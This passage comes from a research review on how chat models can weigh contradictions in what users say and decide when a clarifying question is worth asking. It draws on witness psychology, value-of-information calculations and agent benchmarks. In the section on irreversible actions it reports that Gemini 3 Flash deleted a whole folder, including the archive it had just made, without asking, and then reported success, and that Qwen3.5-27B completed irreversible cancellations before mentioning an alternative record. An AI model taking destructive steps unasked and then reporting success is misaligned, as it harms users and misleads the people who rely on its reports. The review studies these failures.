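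Two of three earlier mock-jury experiments that Berman reviews, however, found no effect on verdicts. The fall in convictions also overstates the loss of trust, because jurors must acquit if they have a reasonable doubt, and a modest loss of trust in the main witness can be enough to create one. But jurors also thought less of the witness when she contradicted herself. They rated her below 3, compared with 4.34 when she was consistent, on a scale from 0 to 6 that combined credibility, honesty and similar qualities. Berman contrasts this with data on 612 attempts to identify a person from photographs, in which the consistency of a witness's descriptions had an average correlation of only 0.10 with a correct identification. The penalty for adding new details is especially hard to justify, since witnesses usually get such details right.

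The same pattern appears in real prosecutions. Martschuk and colleagues (2024) reviewed 56 Australian case files on child sexual abuse. Where prosecutors had recorded concerns about a complainant's inconsistency, 82.3% of cases ended in acquittal or were dropped by the prosecution before a verdict. Where they regarded the complainant as largely consistent, 78% ended in conviction. These figures show how much consistency counts in practice, but not whether it should, because nobody could independently check which allegations were true.

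### Discrepancies in asylum seekers' accounts

Asylum officials often have little evidence except the applicant's story, and many look for contradictions in it. *Untested assumptions* reports that looking for contradictions was the most common rule of thumb among members of the Swedish Migration Board. British guidelines around 2000 allowed officials to cite discrepancies as a reason to refuse asylum.

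In *Discrepancies in autobiographical memories* (2002), Herlihy, Scragg and Turner tested whether honest people would pass such a check. They interviewed 39 refugees from Kosovo and Bosnia twice, 3 to 32 weeks apart. The UK had already admitted all of them through a group programme, so they had no obvious reason to invent anything. Each answered the same 15 questions about one traumatic event and one ordinary event, and all 39 gave accounts that differed between interviews. They averaged 32 discrepancies for every 100 pieces of information in the first interview. This count included new information, so it can't be compared with the film witnesses' 3.4%, which covered only contradictions.

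One refugee first said that military police had "slapped around" his group, and later that they had "badly beaten" them. Herlihy, Scragg and Turner suggest that he may have been in a different mood at the second interview. Some refugees in their study had lived through several similar events and may have described a different one the second time, or combined two. Discrepancies were more common in details that the refugees considered peripheral, although this result weakened in some statistical checks.

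Among refugees with severe post-traumatic stress, longer gaps between interviews were associated with more discrepancies, with a correlation of 0.70. Other refugees showed no such pattern. The comparison was unplanned and the groups were small, so the finding needs confirming. If it holds, officials who treat discrepancies as a sign of lying are most likely to disbelieve the most traumatised applicants, especially after a long wait.

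### When inconsistency is a sign of deceit

The refugee study shows that honest people contradict themselves, but liars might still do so more often. *What does consistency reveal about credibility?* combines results from 52 studies comparing liars with truth-tellers, with about 4,370 participants in total. The gap between the groups, *g*, is the difference between their averages in standard deviations. The table's last column converts *g* into the chance that a randomly chosen liar is less consistent than a randomly chosen truth-teller, assuming bell-shaped distributions. At 50%, consistency would not help tell them apart.

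| What the researchers compared | *g* | Chance that the liar is less consistent |
|---|---|---|
| Details within one statement | 0.22 | about 56% |
| Two statements by the same person | 0.05 | about 51% |
| Statements by people who share a story | 0.39 (not statistically significant) | about 61% |
| A statement and outside evidence | 1.38 | about 84% |

A contradiction within one chat most resembles the first row. There, the effect was small and fragile and came mainly from outright contradictions, which were rare. The second row is closer to a user who returns weeks later with a different story, and there liars were as consistent as truth-tellers. The psychologists Pär Anders Granhag and Leif Strömwall have proposed that this is because liars prepare a story and try to repeat it, whereas truth-tellers rebuild the event from memory each time, which introduces small changes. Liars do contradict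 themselves more when asked a surprising question, such as where the nearest diners were sitting in a restaurant they claim to have visited.

Comparing a statement with outside evidence works far better, particularly when the interviewer reveals the evidence late or gradually. But a chat model often has no outside evidence, and what it has may be wrong. The experimenters knew what their participants had done, whereas a linked medical record may still list a drug the patient stopped taking last year.

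Most people who ask a chatbot for help probably have little reason to lie to it, which further weakens the case for suspicion. Suppose that 5% of users with a medical question are lying, and that 20% of liars contradict themselves, compared with 10% of honest users. This twofold difference is a generous assumption given the small effect in the first row. Out of 1,000 users, 10 of the 50 liars and 95 of the 950 honest users would contradict themselves. A model that treated every contradiction as a lie would therefore be wrong about nine times in ten.

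### What a model may infer

The likely cause of a contradiction is a better guide to which statement is false than the order of the statements. In the warfarin case, the user made a general denial and then named a particular drug, so the warfarin looks more like a newly recalled detail, which witnesses usually get right. It is also easier to forget a daily tablet when answering a broad question than to imagine taking one. So the user probably takes warfarin, although none of the witness experiments tested this type of contradiction separately.

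The model can still use most of the rest of the account, but it should recheck statements that the same mistake could have affected. If the user misunderstood "regular medicines", they may also have misunderstood a question about "medical conditions". If they mixed up their own prescriptions with their mother's, every dose they have mentioned is in doubt. If there are many contradictions, the model has some reason to think the user is guessing and to rely less on details they seem unsure of.

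A contradiction alone does not justify treating the user as a liar. Suspicion becomes more reasonable when the account conflicts with reliable outside evidence and the user stands to gain from the false version. Even then, the evidence may be out of date or concern someone else. A model that silently picks one version will miss the reason for the contradiction. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, advises that discussing a contradiction with the person may well reveal a plausible reason for it.

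## Deciding whether a question is worth asking

A clarifying question is worth asking only if the reply could change what the model does and that change would matter more to the user than the delay and effort of replying.

### The rule

Suppose a model has to choose an action *a* without knowing a fact *s*. Let L(a, s) be the loss to the user if the model chooses *a* and the fact turns out to be *s*. If the model acts now, the best it can do is choose the action with the lowest expected loss, which is the average over the possible values of *s*, weighted by their probabilities. If it learned *s* first, it could choose the best action for each value. The difference between the two expected losses is the value of knowing the fact:

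V = minₐ E[L(a, s)] − E[minₐ L(a, s)]

The model should ask a question when the expected benefit of learning the fact is greater than the burden of asking. That benefit is never negative, because the model can still choose the action it would have chosen without knowing the fact.

Decision theorists call V the expected value of perfect information. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 1961 book by Raiffa and Schlaifer and a 1966 paper by Ronald Howard. In *Learning to Ask Good Questions* (2018), Rao and Daumé used it to rank clarifying questions, working with about 77,000 posts from StackExchange, a group of help forums where people often ask a poster for missing details.

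"Perfect" means that the reply settles the fact completely. Many replies settle it only partly, so Dong and colleagues value each question separately. For every reply the user might give, the model works out how the probabilities would change and how well its best action would then do. It averages these results, weighted by how likely each reply is, and compares the average with acting now. It asks the question with the largest gain after subtracting the burden of asking, and stops when no question would leave a net gain.

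### The warfarin case in numbers

Suppose the model estimates a 60% chance that the user takes warfarin. The losses below are illustrative. A loss of 0 means the drug is the best one available for that person, and the loss of 2 means slightly weaker pain relief.

| Recommendation | Loss if the user takes warfarin (60%) | Loss if not (40%) | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ibuprofen | 100 | 0 | 60 |
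| Paracetamol | 0 | 2 | 0.8 |

If the model has to answer now, it should recommend paracetamol, with an expected loss of 0.8. If the contradiction were resolved, the model could recommend the right drug every time and the loss would be 0. Resolving it would therefore reduce the expected loss by 0.8, but asking the question adds a loss of 1, so the question is not worth asking. The model should instead recommend paracetamol and flag the contradiction. The flag takes a moment to read, and a user who does not take warfarin can then say so.

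Now suppose the pain comes from a badly inflamed joint, for which paracetamol does little. Withholding ibuprofen from someone who could safely take it might then mean a loss of 40 instead of 2. Paracetamol is still the better guess, but its expected loss rises to 0.4 × 40 = 16. Knowing the truth would avoid that loss, so the model should ask.

Asking a question carries the risk that the user never replies. If one user in ten left on seeing the question and took ibuprofen, asking would add an expected loss of 0.1 × 60 = 6. In the case of the inflamed joint, asking would still be better than guessing, because its total loss would be 7 rather than 16. A model can avoid most of this risk by giving a provisional recommendation along with its question. Doing so also reduces the loss from the question itself, and if that loss fell below 0.8, the question would be worth asking even in the original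 case.

The result also depends on the 60% estimate. With the original losses and a loss of 1 for asking, the model should recommend ibuprofen if the chance of warfarin is below 1%, recommend paracetamol if it is above 50%, and ask if it is in between. With the higher loss of 40, the model should ask if the chance is between 1% and 97.5%.

*Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (Horvitz, 1999) described thresholds of this kind. In a "mixed-initiative" system, either the person or the program can take the lead. The paper's example was LookOut, a Microsoft program that read incoming email and offered to schedule meetings. LookOut estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. It did nothing if the probability was low, went ahead if it was high, and asked in between. An unwanted question annoys people less than an unwanted action, but asking is less useful than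 doing what the user wants. Users could set the two thresholds. LookOut could also fall back on a safer action, much like recommending paracetamol. If it could not tell which day an email meant, it opened the calendar at the most likely week.

### When the user's reply may be wrong

The calculations so far assume that the user's reply is always true. Suppose instead that it is wrong 10% of the time, whichever answer is true. In the inflamed-joint case, the expected loss after asking is then 7.6, so the question reduces the loss by 8.4 instead of 16. At an error rate of about 20%, the reduction no longer makes up for the loss of 1 from asking.

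In the original case, a 10% error rate makes the question worthless. If the user denies taking warfarin, there is still a 14% chance that they take it, which makes ibuprofen far too risky, so the model would recommend paracetamol whatever the user replied. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) gives a related condition, that a question has no positive information value if the answer does not change the model's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its later actions. Permissions are included because a user can authorise an action without telling the model any new fact.

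*CAPTURE* (2026) derives a simpler rule for choices in which both possible mistakes are equally bad. The model should ask if its chance of being wrong without asking is greater than the error rate of the replies plus the burden of asking, measured as a fraction of the loss from a mistake. For example, a model with a 30% chance of being wrong should ask if replies are wrong 10% of the time and the burden of asking is 0.05, since 0.30 is more than 0.15. The rule does not fit the painkiller case, where one mistake is far worse than the other.

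A user who has contradicted themselves may well repeat the mistake. For example, someone who doesn't think of warfarin as a medicine will probably give the same wrong answer if asked again about regular medicines. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) tested models with simulated users who gave vague, irrelevant, contradictory or false replies, or refused to reply, and found that the models' performance varied with the kind of user.

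Real people also leave out facts that a model needs. In *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026), 19 people played a staff member who knows facts that a planning agent lacks. When the agent submitted a wrong plan, 43% of their replies rejected it or hinted at the problem without stating the fact that would correct it. An ordinary simulated user withheld the fact in only 7% of such replies. The participants were playing a role, but the gap is large enough to suggest that tests with simulated users exaggerate how much a model learns from replies. The finding is also a reason not to count on the user to correct a wrong guess.

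### When several facts are missing

The value of one fact can depend on another. Suppose the user with the inflamed joint also has a 10% chance of a stomach ulcer, and that ibuprofen causes a loss of 100 for anyone with an ulcer, as it does for anyone on warfarin. The table shows the expected loss when the model learns different facts before it answers.

| What the model learns first | Expected loss | Saving |
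|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 14.4 | |
| Whether the user has an ulcer | 14.4 | 0 |
| Whether the user takes warfarin | 4 | 10.4 |
| Both | 0 | 14.4 |

Asking only about the ulcer saves nothing, because the possibility that the user takes warfarin already rules out ibuprofen. If the user says they do not take warfarin, ibuprofen becomes the better choice, and knowing about the ulcer saves 10. The model should therefore ask about warfarin first, and about the ulcer only if the user does not take warfarin. A model that values questions one at a time can also stop too early, because when two facts are useful only together, neither question looks worth asking by itself.

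Tang and colleagues measured this effect in planning tasks. They used a solver to compute each missing fact's regret, which is the loss that the safest plan can still incur while the fact is unknown, on a scale from 0 to 1. In one task, an agent planned door-to-door rides for two vehicles. The regret of a 25-minute limit on each ride rose from 0 on its own to 0.141 once the agent knew the other facts, while the regret of an early return time for one vehicle fell from 0.353 to 0.007.

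A further experiment tested whether models ask about the facts that matter. Each task paired facts that changed the best plan with similar-sounding facts that did not, such as an early return time for the other vehicle. Three of the four models asked questions regularly. Before submitting their first plan, they learned 39% to 52% of the facts that mattered and 32% to 41% of those that did not. On the larger tasks, they showed no clear preference for useful facts. GPT-6.1 Sol asked roughly 11 questions per larger task but learned only 37% of the facts that mattered.

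### When the action cannot be undone

A mistake does less harm if someone can reverse it. Suppose an agent is 90% sure which of two hotel bookings the user wants to cancel, and asking counts as a loss of 1. If the hotel will restore a booking for a small fee, a mistake might count as a loss of 5. The expected loss from going ahead is then 0.5, so the agent should go ahead. If the room is gone for good and a mistake counts as a loss of 500, the expected loss is 50, so the agent should ask, even though it is just as sure as in the first case.

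*Revisable by Design* (2026) sorts actions by what it takes to undo them. Some actions, such as reading a file, change nothing. Some can be reversed exactly, some can be remedied only with difficulty, and some are permanent. A better model cannot make an action easier to undo, but better tools can, for example by adding an undo function. Developers can also arrange a task so that the irreversible steps come last, which leaves the model more time to ask questions.

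Agents do not always check with the user before taking irreversible actions. In a case from *AgentAbstain* (2026), the instructions began with archiving a single file and ended with permanently deleting everything in the documents folder. Gemini 3 Flash deleted everything, including the archive it had just made, without asking, and reported success. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) tested agents on requests that could refer to more than one record. In one condition, Qwen3.5-27B mentioned the other matching record in 63% of the runs in which it made an irreversible cancellation, but only after the cancellation had gone through, too late to prevent the loss.

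On a long task, a question loses value as the work proceeds because each step can make earlier choices harder to reverse. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) put an upper limit on the value that remains. If a share C of the steps so far depended on the missing fact, the fact keeps at most 1 − C of its original value. To measure the decline, they gave agents the missing information at fixed points in a task, whether or not the agents had asked. The table shows the share of tasks that agents completed at least once in three attempts on a benchmark that requires software tools.

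| When the agent received the information | Missing goal | Missing data source |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
| 10% of the way through | 78% | 46% |
| 50% | 44% | 36% |
| 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through did almost as well as one that knew it from the start, but one that learned it halfway through lost most of the benefit. Learning the data source very late was apparently worse than never learning it. The agent could in theory ignore late information, but it may instead abandon usable work and have no time to redo it. The difference may also be due to chance, because each kind of information was tested on only 5 to 28 combinations of task and model. In a separate test on office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked its first question 43% of the way through on average, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 halfway through, both far too late for a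 missing goal.

### How systems estimate the value of a question

To apply the rule, a model has to estimate probabilities, losses and likely replies. Dong and colleagues ask the model for the probabilities and replies. It lists the possible truths with a probability for each, predicts how the user would reply under each one, and revises the probabilities after each imagined reply. They allow only yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions to keep the calculation manageable. The developer still has to supply the losses and the penalty for asking a question.

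One test of this method was a guessing game in which a correct medical diagnosis earned ten times as many points as a correct animal. When each question deducted 0.05 points, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 5.01 with the method, against 3.65 with the best alternative. When the deduction was 0.20, it scored −0.96, although it could have scored 0 by asking nothing. The model must have overestimated how much its questions would help, since with accurate estimates it would not have asked any. Its probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals, which is a drawback for medical use.

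Other systems look for disagreement among sampled answers. *CLAIM* (Yang, Zhao and Dou, 2026) sends a request to several different models, groups the answers by meaning, and computes the entropy of the groups, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of answers in group *i*. The entropy is 0 if all the answers agree and about 0.69 if they split evenly into two groups. The system takes a value of 0.45 or more as a sign that the request needs clarifying. To choose a question, it simulates a reply to each candidate, collects new answers, and picks the question that lowers the entropy most.

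Disagreement is a rough guide, because models can give different answers to a clear request or the same answer to one that lacks an essential fact. CLAIM therefore also has a model read the request and judge whether anything essential is missing. If the two signals conflict, another model decides. Entropy also doesn't measure the stakes. With the original painkiller losses, the question about warfarin is worth most when the chance of warfarin is about 2%. A model would then be 98% sure that the answer is no, so a system that asks only when unsure would not ask.

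Fang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CONTRA*, test directly whether a reply would change the result. Their system, also called CONTRA, is for models that write computer programs, and it checks each candidate question in several steps:

1. It writes two plausible replies to the question.
2. It drops the question if it does not concern what the program must do, or if the user's instructions already answer it.
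3. It writes three programs for each reply and runs all six on the same inputs, at least seven of them.
4. For each reply, it accepts an output as reliable if at least two of the three programs agree on it.
5. It keeps the question only if the two replies lead to different reliable outputs for at least one input.

After each real reply, CONTRA drops any remaining questions the user has already settled. An older method, ClarifyGPT, asks questions when programs written from the same instructions behave differently. But programs can also differ because one of them has a bug, so ClarifyGPT asks many needless questions. CONTRA reduces this problem by requiring agreement within each group of three.

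Fang and colleagues compared the methods on 419 incomplete programming tasks and 80 complete ones, with up to five questions per task. The table shows the results averaged over four models.

| Method | Share of questions asked that were needed | Share of needed questions asked |
|---|---|---|
| The model decides for itself | 42% | 19% |
| A second agent reviews the decision (Ask-or-Assume) | 33% | 24% |
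| ClarifyGPT | 17% | 28% |
| CONTRA | 45% | 38% |

CONTRA did best on both measures, but it still failed to ask more than 60% of the needed questions. With GPT-5-mini, running the programs lowered the share of needed questions that the system asked from 39% to 35%, but raised the share of its questions that were needed from 28% to 36%.

CONTRA tests whether a reply would make a difference, but not how much the difference matters or how likely each reply is. A version for the painkiller case would compare the recommendation for a user on warfarin with the one for a user who is not. These would differ, so the test would keep the question even when knowing the truth saves only 0.8. The test is therefore better at removing pointless questions than at deciding whether the remaining ones justify the interruption.

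### What asking recovers on long tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) measured in *LHAW* how much asking questions helps agents that work through dozens of steps. They removed one or two pieces of information from tasks in three existing benchmarks to make 285 incomplete versions, and let agents question a simulated user who knew what was missing. The table shows results for the 100 versions drawn from MCP-Atlas, the benchmark of software tools that Gulati and colleagues also used. A task counts as completed if the agent succeeded at least once in three attempts.

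| Model | Full instructions | Incomplete, no questions | Incomplete, questions allowed | Points gained per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 0.15 |
| GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 0.07 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 100% | 46% | 72% | 0.16 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 87% | 39% | 71% | 0.17 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 0.15 |

Asking questions recovered roughly half or more of the lost performance for most models, but none returned to its original level. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but Sonnet asked 186 questions in total and GPT-5.2 asked more than 400. An LLM judge found that GPT-5.2 over-asked in 38% of the runs in which it asked anything, the highest rate of the five models. Gemini 3 Flash had the highest rate of under-asking, at 31%.

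GPT-5.2's habit of asking did help on SWE-Bench Pro, a set of code repairs, where it asked in 81% of runs and improved from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 11% of runs and did not improve, and Gemini 3 Flash never asked. Whether GPT-5.2 asks too much therefore depends on the task and on the drawbacks of asking. Pu and colleagues leave a single rule that weighs a question's value against its drawbacks to future work. These models date from late 2025, but newer models still differ widely. In the planning tests by Tang and colleagues, GPT-6.1 Sol averaged 8.2 questions per task, Gemini 3.8 Flash 3.9 and GLM-5.3 Flash 0.6.

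Pu and colleagues also varied how burdensome a question seemed by telling Claude Sonnet 4.5 different things about the user. This table includes partial progress on the MCP-Atlas tasks as well as complete success.

| What the prompt said about the user | Questions asked | Gain in progress |
|---|---|---|
| Very busy, interrupt only to avoid a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
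| Doing other work but available | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Waiting to answer questions | 266 | 25.6 points |

The model asked more questions when the prompt suggested that the user was more available, but the additional questions soon helped less. When the prompt did not call the user busy, the model asked 62 more questions than when it did, and gained 6.6 points. When the prompt said the user was waiting to answer, the model asked another 80 questions but gained only 2.3 more points. A developer who knows how busy the users are can therefore get a better balance between questions and performance just by telling the model. These tests covered only missing information, so they do not show whether questions about contradictions bring similar gains.

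### Asking compared with searching again or guessing

An agent with a search engine can look for a missing fact before asking the user. *When Search Agents Should Ask* (Tao, Deng et al., 2026) introduces DiscoBench, a benchmark for testing when an agent should stop searching and ask. Its 211 questions, mostly in Chinese, take several searches to answer and together contain 463 ambiguous or mistaken details. One question mentions an award-winning game by the studio Pathea. Two of its games, *My Time at Portia* and *My Time at Sandrock*, have won awards, and only the user knows which one they mean. An agent that picks the wrong game can carry on to the next step without any sign of the error.

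The researchers sorted the agents' behaviour at 146 of these points, which nine models had all reached:

| What the agent did | Average success at that point |
|---|---|
| Searched, then asked the user | 93.4% |
| Guessed after at most three searches | 56.5% |
| Guessed after more than three searches | 51.9% |

After a few searches, an agent has often found several candidates that fit, and asking the user then helps more than searching again. But the figures probably overstate the benefit of asking. The agents chose when to ask, and they may have searched longest at the hardest points. The simulated user also supplied a clue that the researchers had checked would identify the right candidate, whereas a real user may not remember a detail such as which award a game won. Agents almost never asked before searching, so the results do not show whether an immediate question would have worked as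 well.

Even so, the gap of nearly 40 points appeared in some form in every model, and most models asked at fewer than a third of these places. They were better at choosing what to ask than at deciding to ask. Qwen3.6-Max asked only 0.07 questions per task, but about 95% of its questions addressed the right problem. When the prompt reminded agents that requests might be ambiguous, they recognised many more of the ambiguities, and average accuracy on the full questions rose from 28.6% to 33.7%. But Claude Opus 4.7 asked almost twice as many questions with the reminder, and its accuracy fell from 39.8% to 38.9%.

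## Asking for the missing fact

A model that decides to ask still has to pick the right question and word it so that the user can answer. Medical schools teach this skill as history-taking, and most of it carries over to a text conversation. In recent tests, models worded most of their questions clearly, but they often failed to ask without being told to. Those that did ask tended to stop too early and accept vague answers.

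### How doctors take a history

*The clinical history* (Williams, 2017) suggests that doctors begin with an open question, "How can I help you today?", and follow it with encouragement and the occasional silence. This gives patients a chance to show what worries them before the doctor narrows the subject. *Clinician-Grounded Quality Assurance for AI-Assisted Psychiatric Intake* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) cites a 1987 study by Roter and Hall in which doctors interviewed actors playing patients. The doctors obtained only about 55% of the information that experts considered important. The amount they obtained correlated more strongly with their use of open questions (0.72) than of closed ones (0.37), which a patient can answer in a word or two. The actors worked from prepared cases, so the difference probably isn't explained by some patients being more talkative than others.

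Narrower questions come next, because even a talkative patient leaves things out. Williams notes that patients omit what they think is irrelevant, along with facts so basic to their lives that they no longer notice them. People also leave out facts because they don't know which ones matter. In *LexPilot*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) showed 16 undergraduates real civil cases for two minutes each, then had them write to a legal assistant from memory as if they were the plaintiff. Law students included 86.6% of the details that mattered most to the dispute, while students of other subjects included 68.1% in messages almost as long.

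A good narrow question separates two explanations that both fit the story so far. A patient who lost consciousness may have fainted or had a seizure, so the doctor asks how they felt just before and just after. Narrow questions about medicines can also uncover medical history. According to StatPearls (2026), an online medical reference, a patient who lists several vitamin supplements may have had weight-loss surgery, which they did not think of as a medical condition.

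The doctor also checks for danger signs, even if the patient's story does not suggest any. For example, a doctor asks a sexually active woman with lower abdominal pain about her last period, because the cause could be an ectopic pregnancy. One question is often not enough. In a pilot by Shi and colleagues, a clinician interviewed a simulated patient who deflected a question about self-harm. The clinician kept asking about the subject for six messages in a row, moving from loss of pleasure to hopelessness and finally to whether the patient had the means to act.

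Before finishing, the doctor can summarise the history and let the patient correct it. Williams says that doctor and patient construct the history together, and that most junior doctors have had a patient contradict their careful summary on a ward round. This is professional experience, not a controlled comparison, but Shi and colleagues found a type of error that a summary could catch. After their interviews, GPT-4o gave definite answers on topics that had not come up about twice as often as clinicians did (57% against 28%). All of these guesses were negative, such as that the patient had no children, and nearly all were right. Reading them back would give the patient a chance to correct the wrong ones.

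If the patient cannot supply a fact, someone else may be able to. Advice for medical students from the US Society for Academic Emergency Medicine (SAEM, 2008) describes a man with diabetes, heart failure and three days of vomiting who cannot name most of his medicines. He probably knows which pharmacy he uses, so the doctor can phone the pharmacist. Relatives, ambulance crews and old records can also help, though the doctor needs the patient's permission to discuss the history with family or friends.

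### How wording changes the answer

A leading question suggests its own answer, as the question with "smashed into" did in the car-crash experiment. Williams advises doctors to remove hidden assumptions from their questions. "How long have you had the ulcer?" assumes there is an ulcer, and "You don't have any stomach problems, do you?" encourages the answer no.

A compound question asks two things at once. If a model asks "Do you take warfarin or have kidney disease?", a "yes" could refer to either, and "no, my kidneys are fine" leaves the warfarin unsettled. SAEM tells students to slow down and ask one question at a time, but models often ask several together. Pu and colleagues had an LLM judge check the questions agents asked while working on incomplete tasks. It found a quality fault, most often a compound question, in 97% of the GPT-5.2 runs that included a question and in 45% of such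 Gemini 3 Flash runs. Asking still helped GPT-5.2 a good deal, but the simulated user could respond to every part of a question, whereas a person typing on a phone may answer only the last part.

Jargon can cause misunderstandings in both questions and answers. A user may say no to "Are you anticoagulated?" because they don't know the word. Patients also borrow technical terms, and Williams warns that "hypoglycaemic" may just mean very hungry. StatPearls recommends using everyday words and asking each question in more than one way, since some patients don't think of a condition they have as a medical problem. Neither StatPearls nor SAEM reports an experiment on how much jargon distorts answers, so the case for plain words rests on clinical experience and common sense.

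### Asking in a text conversation

A model should first ask about the fact that determines which other facts matter. In the painkiller case, that fact is the warfarin. Huang and colleagues tested whether the order of questions matters, using diagnostic pathways from clinical guidelines. In one pathway, the doctor must know whether pelvic pain is recent or long-standing before choosing an examination. Models that asked for the facts in the wrong order reached the right diagnosis or decision less often, even when they eventually got every fact they needed.

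*Optimal Question Selection from a Large Question Bank for Clinical Field Recovery* (2026) compared ways of choosing questions for a psychiatric intake interview. Following the order of a clinical form worked far better than choosing questions at random. But the form allowed only one question per topic, which worked poorly when patients were less forthcoming. A fixed order is therefore better than none, but a model needs to be ready to ask again if the first answer is evasive.

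A model can sometimes warn about danger signs in its first reply instead of asking about them, since a chat user may never write back. For example, it can tell the user to get urgent help if they take warfarin and either have black stools or have recently hit their head.

The evidence mostly favours spreading questions over several messages. Huang and colleagues found that, with the same total number of questions, models often obtained more of the necessary facts by asking over several turns than by asking everything at once, probably because each reply helped them choose the next question. But on some arithmetic problems, models limited to one question per turn often stopped too early and guessed. Real users may also leave before answering a long series of questions. A sensible default is to ask one question alongside a provisional answer. If two or three facts each matter regardless of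 what the others turn out to be, the model can ask for them together in a short numbered list, so that the user can see which they have answered.

Offering options makes a question easier to answer and shows what kind of answer would help. In an example from Gulati and colleagues, GPT-5.2 asked whether to use the first quarter of the financial year or of the calendar year. Claude Sonnet 4.5 tended to ask broader questions, such as which format the user wanted, but did better on those tasks. The models differ in too many ways for this to be evidence against offering options. The main risk is that the list omits the true answer and the user picks the nearest one. Adding "something else" and "not sure" reduces that risk.

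Giving a reason for the question also helps. StatPearls advises doctors to tell patients that health questions are coming, and to reassure those who fear judgment that their answers will help find and treat the cause. Chat users need a reason even more, because a question about kidney disease can seem intrusive when they only asked about a sore knee. The reason should not reveal which answer would get the user what they want. For example, the model could say "This affects which painkillers are safe for you." Saying "I can only recommend ibuprofen if you say no" would encourage a user who wants ibuprofen to say no.

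When the user does not know, the model should ask for something they can check. A user who is unsure whether they take warfarin can read the name on the box, look at a repeat prescription or ring the pharmacy. They may also know whether they have regular blood tests to check their clotting, which people on warfarin need. If none of this settles the matter, the model should recommend what is safe either way. SAEM likewise accepts that emergency doctors sometimes have to act on little or no history.

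Here is how these points apply to the painkiller case:

| Weak question | Problem | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| "You're not on any blood thinners, are you?" | Suggests the answer "no" | "Are you taking warfarin at the moment?" |
| "Do you take warfarin, and have you had ulcers or kidney or liver trouble?" | A single "no" may cover only part of it | "Have you ever had a stomach ulcer?", once the user has said they do not take warfarin |
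| "Are you receiving anticoagulant therapy?" | The user may not know the term | "Do you take anything to stop your blood clotting, such as warfarin or apixaban?" |
| "Can you tell me more about your health?" | Gives no hint of what matters | "Which tablets have you taken this week, including any you bought without a prescription?" |
| "Do you take any regular medicines?" | Repeats wording that has already failed | "Is there anything you take every day, even if you've taken it for years?" |

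A complete reply might read, "Are you taking warfarin? It affects which painkillers are safe for you. If you're not sure, you can check the name on the box. Until you know, you should avoid ibuprofen and aspirin. Paracetamol at the dose on the packet is usually the safer choice, unless you have liver disease."

### Whether models ask at all

A model that can recognise an unclear question may still answer it without asking for clarification. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, gave ten models 1,000 factual questions, of which 575 had more than one reasonable reading. The answer to "Who was the president?" depends on the year, and the answer to "Who played Annie?" depends on the film. When asked directly whether each question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When told to answer the questions instead, the same models asked for clarification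 in at most about 5% of ambiguous cases. Supplying relevant Wikipedia passages lowered that rate further.

The gap is real but probably smaller than it looks. Many of the models also called clear questions ambiguous, so part of their apparent recognition of ambiguity was a tendency to answer yes. The judge classified each reply as an answer, a refusal or a clarifying question, so a reply that covered every possible reading would count as an ordinary answer. The models were also old, with GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet among the most capable.

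More recent evidence from law supports the same conclusion. In a pilot for LexPilot, Zhang, Li and colleagues gave three models requests for legal advice that lacked essential facts. The models told the user about the gap in only 4.2% to 7.3% of cases. In 34% to 41% they predicted the verdict anyway, and in 20% to 32% they gave general advice without discussing how the missing facts might change it.

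Models ask much more often when a developer gives them a way to do so. The agents in the next table had a tool for asking a simulated user about tasks with missing details.

| Model | Software-tool tasks (Pu and colleagues) | Office tasks (Pu and colleagues) | Office tasks (Gulati and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 97% of runs | 87% | 52% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 48% | not reported |
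| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 79% | 23% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 18% | not reported |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 32% | 0% |

The ideal rate of asking is below 100%, because in roughly a fifth of these tasks the agents could reliably work out the missing detail. The two sets of office tasks came from the same benchmark, a simulated software company, yet Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 79% of runs in one experiment and 23% in the other. How often a model asks therefore depends heavily on the setup, and one experiment's rate is weak evidence of how the model will behave elsewhere.

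Even current models are poor at recognizing when they need to ask. In the main LexPilot test, models were prompted to predict the verdict if they had the facts and to ask if they did not. Half of the 864 consultations lacked something essential, and the rest were complete. The scores are macro-F1, which averages performance on the two kinds of consultation. A perfect score is 1, and a model that always gave the same response would score 0.33. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.72, GPT-5.6 Sol 0.71 and Qwen3.8-Max 0.60. The prompt made models more likely to ask unnecessary questions, which Zhang, Li and colleagues considered less dangerous than giving a premature verdict.

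### Whether they ask the right thing

The rules of a puzzle determine which fact is missing, so researchers can check whether a model has picked the right question. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) gives models problems that one more fact would solve and has them choose the question from a list. The logic problems are about an imaginary woman called Alice. One rule might be that if Alice is jittery and strange, she is stubborn, and the model has to find the one other trait it needs to know about to work out whether she is pleasant. In the planning problems, the model has to choose which unknown fact about a block's position it needs to find the shortest way to rearrange a stack.

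The best models chose the right question more than 90% of the time on school arithmetic. The best result on logic was 50%, from OpenAI's o1-preview, and the best on planning was 47%, from an experimental Gemini 2.0 model. A simple search program that looked ten steps ahead found the right question in 99.8% of the logic problems and 93.9% of the planning problems, so the problems were solvable. Li and colleagues also rescored the models on only the problems those models could solve when given all the facts. This raised most planning scores by several points but barely changed the logic scores, so finding the missing fact is partly a separate skill from reasoning with it.

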